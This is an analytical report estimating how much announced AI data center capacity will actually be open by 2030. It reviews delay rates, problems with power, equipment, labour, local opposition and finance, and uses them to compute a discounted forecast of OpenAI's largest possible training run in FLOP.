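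The reply is persuasive about Sightline's sample, but a stable forecast may not be accurate. SemiAnalysis had already moved doubtful projects to later years, so the 1% and 5% measure how often it was surprised, not how far companies miss their own dates. Early openings at some sites can also offset late ones at others in a continental total. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in showing that its model beats cheaper ones.

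### How 2026 turned out

Independent counts support SemiAnalysis on how much was under construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses monthly satellite images to record when foundations are laid and steel goes up. American developers started 38 GW in the past 12 months, twice the roughly 19 GW they started between late 2024 and late 2025. At normal build times, much of that 19 GW would open in 2026. Cleanview includes data centers that Sightline leaves out, but the gap between 19 GW and Sightline's 5 GW is probably too wide for that to explain.

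Deliveries also grew. Hyperscalers' own capacity rose from 30 GW in 2025 to 39 GW in 2026, and their leased capacity from 37 to 52 GW, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), a Greek report on a survey by the consultancy DatacenterHawk. The leased figure probably includes contracts for unfinished buildings, because the survey's colocation total does. If the owned figure covers only finished buildings, hyperscalers alone added 9 GW, which is within the 8 to 11 GW that Sightline's forecast implied for all large projects worldwide.

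These totals can't show how many projects met their dates. In a small sample of five gigawatt-scale campuses that Epoch AI followed, all missed their projected months, but together they had about 85% of the expected power at the end of July.

| Source | Sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 110 large projects due in 2025 | apparently, not open in the planned year | 26% |
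| Sightline Climate | 16 GW due in 2026 | not open by the end of the year | 30 to 50% (forecast) |
| SynMax | US sites due in 2026 | more than three months late | about 40% (forecast) |
| GlobalData | 583 projects announced in 2025 | construction not started by June 2026 | 90% |
| Oxford Smith School and Marex | planned AI data centers | behind schedule | 35 to 50% |
| Rystad Energy | 300 GW planned in the US for 2027–2030 | expected to open by the end of 2030 | 121 GW |
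| Knuhtsen and colleagues | North American capacity at the end of 2026 | change in forecast over six months | about 1% (owned), under 5% (leased) |

SynMax's 40% is the best guide to the chance that a frontier lab's campus already under construction will be delayed by more than three months. It covers similar sites and defines a delay clearly. It also fits the record of the five gigawatt-scale campuses, at least two of which, Abilene and Prometheus, slipped by more than three months. Sightline's 30 to 50% mostly covers projects with weaker backing.

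The share of capacity missing at a given date is smaller, as it was at those five campuses in July. SemiAnalysis's figure of under 5% suggests that the loss across a whole market can be small when the forecaster has already excluded speculative projects. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, so the figure for leased sites is the more relevant of the two. But the largest training run may depend on a single campus, in which case other sites could not make up for a delay like Project Jupiter's.

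Neither figure suits a campus planned for 2029 or 2030 where work has not started. Rystad's 26% is closer, although a campus with a well-funded customer and a power contract should be given a higher chance than the average project on a list full of speculative ones. Forecasters also disagree about the total. *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, a post on a forum for investment professionals, reports that BloombergNEF raised its forecast for American capacity in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW. Rystad expects about 177 GW in 2029. BloombergNEF may be counting only IT power, but 118 GW of IT power would still mean only about 153 GW for the facilities.

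Announcements can also fall while construction rises. Developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Munis (2026) took this drop as a sign of a slowdown, but construction starts more than doubled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

### The Abilene expansion

Some cancelled capacity goes to another user. The 600 MW expansion at Abilene would have brought the campus to nearly 2 GW. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reports that Oracle wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings there. Besides the year's wait for power, Tom's Hardware lists failed financing talks and winter weather that disrupted liquid cooling and shut several buildings for days.

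When the plan collapsed in March 2026, many news reports described it only as "canceled", and Oracle called the coverage false. The lease did fall through, but Oracle's 4.5 GW contract with OpenAI remained in place. OpenAI's Sachin Katti wrote that the company had chosen to put the additional capacity in other locations.

Nvidia paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit to hold the vacant space and approached Meta about leasing it, reportedly to keep AMD's chips out. Microsoft took the space instead, as part of a 900 MW site next to the campus. In October, Cleanview recorded the start of a 450 MW building there for Microsoft. If Crusoe completes the site, Abilene will gain more capacity than OpenAI gave up, though probably later.

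The cancellation still matters for the largest training run, because OpenAI has only 1.2 GW at Abilene and Microsoft will control the rest.

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe such moves as routine. Hyperscalers hold land in many places, and when one site has problems they often drop it quietly and build elsewhere. Lists of announcements may then include both the abandoned site and its replacement, which is another form of double counting. It is harder to find new users for speculative projects, because a developer without power or permits has little to offer them.

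### Power, equipment and labour

Access to power is the most common obstacle. In a survey of 400 industry professionals by the project management company Turner & Townsend, 56% called it a significant obstacle, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*. More than half said a utility connection typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said it takes longer. The wait is much longer in the most crowded places: the research firm Bernstein puts it at three to four years in Northern Virginia, Frankfurt and London (reported in The Tribune's *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027*), and Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

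Speculative requests add to the queues. In April 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, mostly data centers, compared with the state's record demand of about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of this to be phantom demand. Utilities have begun to charge for places in the queue. From January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus. Such rules should remove weak projects more than they delay strong ones.

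Many of the largest campuses plan to generate some or all of their own power. In Sightline's survey, projects with such plans made up fewer than 10% of the total but nearly half of the capacity. Generating power on site moves the bottleneck to turbines, and manufacturers plan to deliver some of those ordered in 2025 only between 2028 and 2030. If waits stay that long, a developer who orders turbines in 2027 would get them in 2030 at the earliest.

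Transformers and switchgear have lead times of 80 to 100 weeks, according to Bernstein. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quotes of three to five years for one transformer component, and that several large manufacturers have sold their output three to four years ahead. Hyperscalers therefore order equipment before they start construction. Buyers also pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, so the shortage affects newcomers most. If a project fails, its place goes to the next buyer, and the equipment still ends up in a data center.

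Worker shortages can delay a campus even when it has everything else it needs. Construction executives told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters. Just over a quarter of Turner & Townsend's survey respondents thought they had enough contractors for their backlog, and American construction costs for large data centers rose 13% in 2026. GlobalData notes that nearly one in five American electricians is 55 or older and expects about 41% of the country's construction workforce to retire by 2031. Training replacements takes years, so the shortage will probably last until 2030. Many developers also lack experience, with first-timers building almost half of the American pipeline, according to a *Bloomberg* column quoted by The Week.

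### Local opposition and the Texas pauses

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that moratoria hardly mattered because they fell in places with few data centers. The four Indiana counties they named had no data centers, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. They agreed that opposition could slow a well-funded project, as it did at Project Jupiter, but thought it rarely stopped one.

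Events since then have weakened the argument about location. In August ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, paused approvals for new large data center connections pending an audit of its queue that is due in December. In September the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits, including air permits for on-site power plants. It resumed on November 17, but the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from January 19. Texas is the largest market for planned data centers. Cleanview now counts nine states whose governors or governors-elect have imposed or promised a pause. Together, these states have 41% of planned American capacity.

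The direct effect of pauses looks modest. Rystad estimates that a Texas pause lasting until new rules take effect in September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, and that extending it by a year would delay more than 10 GW. Most of that capacity would still open by the end of 2030. By comparison, slow construction already pushes nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–2028, or more than 20 GW, past its planned year. Pauses mainly affect projects that still need approval, so the campuses already under construction at Abilene and Shackelford should be mostly unaffected. A Texas campus due to break ground in 2027 and train a model in 2030 has much less room for delay.

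The market research firm ABI Research (2026) expects a larger effect. It thinks the 70 GW already under construction in the United States will largely proceed, but the 276 GW still in planning is at risk. The firm counts more than 500 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centers in 2026. It expects large training clusters to move to federal land, to remote campuses with their own power, and to countries such as Canada.

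Opposition can also stop the grid work that a data center depends on. In Melbourne, a utility suspended part of an upgrade for the data center operator NextDC because of objections from residents and others, which delayed the site's next power increase until 2028. The delay left NextDC short of money for its other sites. Its shares fell 44% in October 2026, and it shelved all new development, according to The Straits Times' *Australian AI data centre operator NextDC shares shed 44% on revenue delay*.

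### Finance

Power has so far been a bigger obstacle than money for most large projects. Bernstein calls power "the primary gating factor", and the research firm DC Byte found that projects stall midway because of grid connections and permits rather than demand or capital (Connect CRE's *Gap Widens Between Data Center Announcements, Actual Construction*). An August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic similarly suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. For example, Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom let it use chips without buying them outright. But a developer whose revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's can borrow on terms that a newer data center company can't get.

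The companies that build for the labs are also running out of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow, sell shares or let someone else pay for the buildings. In March, Oracle reportedly already had negative free cash flow and more than $100 billion of debt from its Stargate commitments.

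Hyperscalers can lease data centers so that someone else pays to build them. The same five companies have committed about $1.09 trillion to future lease payments, mostly for data centers that have not opened, according to Reuters figures in Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 08.11.2026* (2026). Accounting rules generally keep these obligations off the balance sheet until the buildings operate, so the debt will become more visible as the campuses open. The commitments lower the risk of cancellation by making it expensive to abandon a leased campus, but they also leave hyperscalers less room to commit to campuses for 2029 and 2030.

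A shortage of money or permits would probably appear first in construction starts. These fell 28%, from a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.4 GW in the third, then recovered, with 4.6 GW in October alone. Three buildings, including Microsoft's at Abilene, made up more than a third of the October figure. If they had started a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14%.

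## How large a discount the evidence supports

Each published delay or cancellation rate describes one list of projects, so no single rate suits every announced gigawatt. A forecaster can instead list the sites, give each one a chance of being open in time, and add up the results:

Expected IT power = sum over all sites of (planned IT power × chance that the site is open when the run starts)

Dividing this by the headline capacity gives the discount. For a run to end in 2030, its chips have to be working by mid-April if it lasts 8.6 months, or by late September if it lasts 100 days.

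### Counting sites instead of deals

Without the overlaps, OpenAI's 63 GW of announcements shrinks to 28 GW of chip orders, with about 14 GW of IT power at named sites by 2030 to run them. A forecast should still include the other 14 GW of chips, but at a much lower probability because they have no building yet.

Lists of sites can also double-count data centers. Developers often apply for power in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best location, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). A list of requests to utilities therefore includes some data centers several times, which rarely happens in a list of sites with visible construction.

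### Discounts that forecasters have stated

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has published unusually explicit figures for such a discount. In *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) report that large power users due to connect between 2022 and 2024 did so about 220 days late on average, and that data centers drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. Of the load due in 2024 from projects that had only a utility executive's letter vouching for them, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

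ERCOT turned these findings into rules. It delayed every new large user by 180 days, counted data centers at 49.8% of their request, and counted projects with only a letter at 55.4%. If both percentages apply to the same project, a data center with only a letter counts for 28% of its request, close to the 26% that Rystad Energy expects for American capacity planned for 2029–2030.

The 49.8% measures power drawn, which can be low even when the building is finished. A data center may open with half its halls empty, or its operator may request more power than the chips will ever use. The figure therefore probably overstates how much capacity fails to appear.

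ERCOT also changed its discount depending on what the forecast was for. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), used for planning power lines, counted contracted loads in full and dropped the 180-day delay. When predicting its own fee income, where an overestimate would leave it short of money, ERCOT assumed a 365-day delay and counted only 20% of the energy from projects with just a letter. A forecaster of training compute has no such reason to estimate high or low, so the ERCOT discount that falls between these two is the most useful comparison.

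Texas utilities reported 208 GW of total demand for 2030, which ERCOT adjusted down to 138 GW. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics expects 120 GW, according to Utility Dive, an energy news site. These totals include existing demand, so comparing them directly understates the discount. Subtracting the state's record demand of about 85 GW from each total leaves about 43% of the reported growth in ERCOT's forecast and 28% in Ascend's. Ascend uses the same 55.4% success rate as ERCOT, so the two forecasts are not independent.

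In 2026 ERCOT's standard method produced a forecast of about 368 GW, which few people in the industry found credible. ERCOT (2026) offered the state regulator one forecast based on past completion rates and another based on the progress of individual projects, and the regulator chose the second. Users had requested 450 GW or more, and ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW of that to qualify for its first joint study. By September it had provisionally admitted 191.8 GW and excluded more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Admission is a weak test, because ERCOT still had to check that the projects had land and permits and then calculate how much power each could receive.

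Banks and consultancies have stated discounts of similar size. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centers due within a year had historically opened on time. It expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to open on time, and about 50% over two years. Even so, it forecasts that American additions will rise from 8.5 GW in 2025 to 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. The article reporting these figures calls the additions "scheduled", but the 2026 figure matches the discounted forecast.

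These rates measure whether projects open on time, and much of the late capacity will open a year or two afterward. Kim, writing for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in *From Pipeline to Powered Land*, makes the stronger claim that fewer than half of the announced American projects will ever operate. Her summary doesn't explain how she reached that figure.

Some published totals are already discounted, such as Goldman Sachs' forecast of 95 GW of American capacity at the end of 2027 and BloombergNEF's 118 GW for 2030. Halving either one would discount the same projects twice.

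### A probability for each stage

The table applies this evidence to OpenAI's 28 GW. Each probability is a judgement of the chance that the capacity will be open in time for a training run that ends in 2030, and a forecaster could defend other values within the ranges.

| Stage | Planned IT power | Chance | Range | Expected IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational (Abilene) | 0.8 GW | 100% | | 0.8 GW |
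| Under construction (the other Stargate sites) | 5.6 GW | 85% | 70 to 95% | 4.8 GW |
| Site named, construction not started (Ohio's first phase, Georgia) | 7.5 GW | 50% | 25 to 70% | 3.7 GW |
| Chips ordered, no building named | 14 GW | 25% | 10 to 50% | 3.5 GW |
| Announced only | none | 10% | 5 to 25% | 0 GW |
| Total | 28 GW | | | 12.8 GW (8 to 18 GW) |

The discount is therefore about 0.46, with a range of about 0.3 to 0.65.

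Campuses under construction have a high chance because the five gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI followed were months late, but none was abandoned. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) also finds that the risk has historically narrowed once construction begins. The main threat is Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which has over a quarter of the power in this row. If it never gets its gas pipeline, the row falls to about 70%, the low end of the range.

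For sites where construction hasn't started, 50% is Goldman Sachs' rate over two years and 25% is about Rystad's rate for 2029–2030. OpenAI's Ohio campus should do better than Rystad's average because it has a tenant and Nvidia's financial support. But its first phase opens in stages until 2030, so even a short delay would make some buildings too late for the 2030 forecast. Including the Georgia project in this row is a cautious assumption.

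Possible sites exist for some of the chips without a named building. For example, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the American total, would have about 2 million H100e by January 2028. Time is the main obstacle for the rest. BloombergNEF estimates that the four largest American cloud and internet companies take 5.3 years on average to plan and build a data center, and that other developers take 8.4. At those speeds, a campus planned from 2027 will miss 2030, so most of these chips need a site already in preparation or a build as fast as Colossus 2.

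None of OpenAI's 28 GW is in the "announced only" stage, but roughly 3 GW of Hyperion's headline capacity is, because no evidence supports it. The 10% for this stage is low because SemiAnalysis considers about three-quarters of the requests in Texas phantom demand, and the rest include projects with contracts.

OpenAI's share of the world's AI capacity provides a rough check. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute thought more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide was plausible by 2030. With 12.8 GW of IT power, OpenAI would have 13 to 17% of 100 GW, depending on whether the 100 GW includes cooling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The full 28 GW would require a share two to three times as large.

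### Sites that nobody has announced

The opposite view is that totals like these are too low, because developers will announce more sites that open before 2030. BloombergNEF's record gives this view some support. American data center capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than the firm had forecast, and capacity in Texas was 20% above its forecast, according to Utility Dive. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast mainly because developers had added 101 GW to their announced plans since December 2025. Goldman Sachs also says new projects could make its forecast too low, and thinks heavy spending could cut construction times to as little as one year.

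However, new announcements are the least reliable part of the pipeline. Latitude Media's *Early stage data centers are driving up US power demand forecasts* reports that an earlier increase in BloombergNEF's demand forecast came mainly from projects that had not started construction, while the amount under construction had stayed stable. BloombergNEF finds that companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest American projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to finish a data center after buying the land.

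BloombergNEF's second scenario, which starts from forecast chip sales and ignores limits on power, has 42 GW (36%) more American capacity in 2030 than the main forecast. That gap gives an idea of how large the error could be, so an allowance of about 15 to 35% for unannounced sites seems reasonable for a national total. OpenAI's case doesn't need one, because the chips without a named building already represent sites that are still to come.

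### Adjusting for delay

A uniform delay lowers a trend forecast by the same factor on every date, unlike a forecast based on a list of sites. If capacity doubles every T months and every site opens d months later than the forecast assumes, the true level is the forecast multiplied by 2^(−d/T). The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every 7 months and its power about every 10. A 4-month delay with a 7-month doubling time multiplies the forecast by 0.67, and a 12-month delay with a 10-month doubling time multiplies it by 0.44.

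Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Those are 0.8 and 0.6 of the total, the fractions the formula gives for a doubling time of 8 to 9 months.

Forecasters can easily subtract too much with the formula. A curve fitted to the dates when sites opened already includes past delays, so only additional delay calls for a discount. If campuses are four months late in both 2025 and 2030, the curve needs no correction. If the average delay instead grows from four months to ten, the extra six months at T = 10 multiply the forecast by 0.66.

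Buildings finished late also get newer chips. At a doubling time of 7 months (T = 7), a 12-month delay would cut computing capacity to 0.30 of the forecast, but that assumes the chips are also a year behind. If only construction is late, the doubling time for power applies, which gives 0.44. The two figures differ by one year of improvement in chips.

In a forecast built from a list of sites, a delay matters only if it pushes a site past the forecast date. Most of the Stargate sites should be complete by the end of 2028, so they could slip by more than a year and still be ready for a run that starts in spring 2030. SemiAnalysis expects first power at Project Jupiter in 2029, which would use up much of that margin for that site.

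A short delay can even increase a site's compute. At Shackelford, Epoch AI expects the first five buildings to hold about 308,000 H100e each and the last five to hold between 414,000 and 420,000 each, all with the same 140 MW per building. The sixth building should open only four weeks after the fifth. If the first five slipped by a few months and Oracle filled them with the later chips, the campus would have about 4.2 million H100e instead of 3.6 million. But Oracle may already have ordered the earlier chips, and OpenAI could not use the buildings in the meantime.

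### The 2030 case in FLOP

Epoch AI puts the seven American Stargate sites at about 20 million H100e. This is slightly high, since Epoch's figures for the individual sites add up to about 18 million, and it later cut its estimate for Shackelford by 14%. If one training run used all 20 million for 100 days at 35% utilization, it would total about 1.2e29 FLOP at 8-bit speed, or about 6e28 at 16-bit speed.

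The 26 GW of chip deals from 2025 would come to about 67 million H100e at Shackelford's average of 2,590 per megawatt, assuming that the 26 GW is IT power and that AMD's and Broadcom's chips match Nvidia's. The discounted 12.8 GW would come to about 33 million. The table gives the FLOP for a 100-day run using different shares of the capacity. It uses 8-bit speed to be comparable with the 2e29 forecast, which assumed that developers would switch to 8-bit numbers.

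| Case | H100e | All | 80% | One third | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Stargate sites, no discount | 20 million | 1.2e29 | 9.6e28 | 4.0e28 | 1.2e28 |
| Chip deals of 2025, no discount | 67 million | 4.0e29 | 3.2e29 | 1.3e29 | 4.0e28 |
| OpenAI's capacity after the discount | 33 million | 2.0e29 | 1.6e29 | 6.6e28 | 2.0e28 |

The 80% is Epoch AI's 2024 assumption about the share a developer would put into training at the start of a very large run. One third is the share of AI power demand that all training takes today, as Epoch AI estimates that demand splits about equally between training, experiments and inference. The 10% is the upper end of the range for GPT-6 Astra's share of OpenAI's compute.

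After the discount, OpenAI could reach 2e29 FLOP in 100 days only by using all of its chips. A run of 8.6 months would get 2.6 times as much compute from each chip, so it would need about 38% of them, or 12.5 million H100e. The first phase in Ohio would hold roughly that many. If that phase is late, the run would have to span several states or wait. If the run used the same share of OpenAI's chips as GPT-6 Astra, even 8.6 months would yield only about 5e28 FLOP.

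The discounted case may still be too high for training. A quarter of its power is for chips without a named building, many of them Broadcom chips designed for inference. Leaving out all the chips without a named building reduces every figure in the last row by 27%.

### Which uncertainties are largest

The next table ranks the inputs by how much each can change the result, in powers of ten, where 0.3 is about a factor of 2.

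| Input | Low and high values | Effect in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in one run | 10 to 80% | 0.9 |
| Utilization | 10 to 35% | 0.5 |
| Run length | 100 days to 8.6 months | 0.4 |
| Capacity open in time | 8 to 18 GW | 0.4 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.3 |
| Extra delay in a trend forecast | 4 to 12 months | 0.2 |
| Chip efficiency, four years of gains | 26 to 40% a year | 0.2 |
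| Unit of the headline figure | facility or IT power | 0.1 |

The share of announced capacity that goes to one model matters more than the share that gets built. The low end of the utilization range allows for a run that spends most of its chip time on reinforcement learning. A forecaster can remove errors in number format and in the unit of the headline figure by checking which conventions were used. Checking can also remove double counting, which would add an error of 0.35 powers of ten if the forecast started from 63 GW instead of 28 GW.

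If the share, utilization, run length, capacity and chip efficiency vary independently, their combined range spans about 1.2 powers of ten, from about 1e28 to 2e29 FLOP, with a middle of about 5e28. The trend forecast of 2e29 is therefore possible for OpenAI but at the top of the range. Growth from GPT-6 Astra's rough 1.5e27 to 5e28 in four years would be about 2.4-fold a year, well below the historical four- to fivefold. The largest run by any company should be somewhat above this OpenAI estimate, because Google, Anthropic or another developer could surpass OpenAI.

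Developers can also choose to leave chips idle, for example by pausing training after a new model behaves dangerously in tests. Such a pause would have the same effect on a trend forecast as late construction. If training compute grows fourfold a year and pauses put the largest run three months behind schedule, the 2030 level would be about 30% lower. A longer halt could push the run past 2030 even if every building opened on time.
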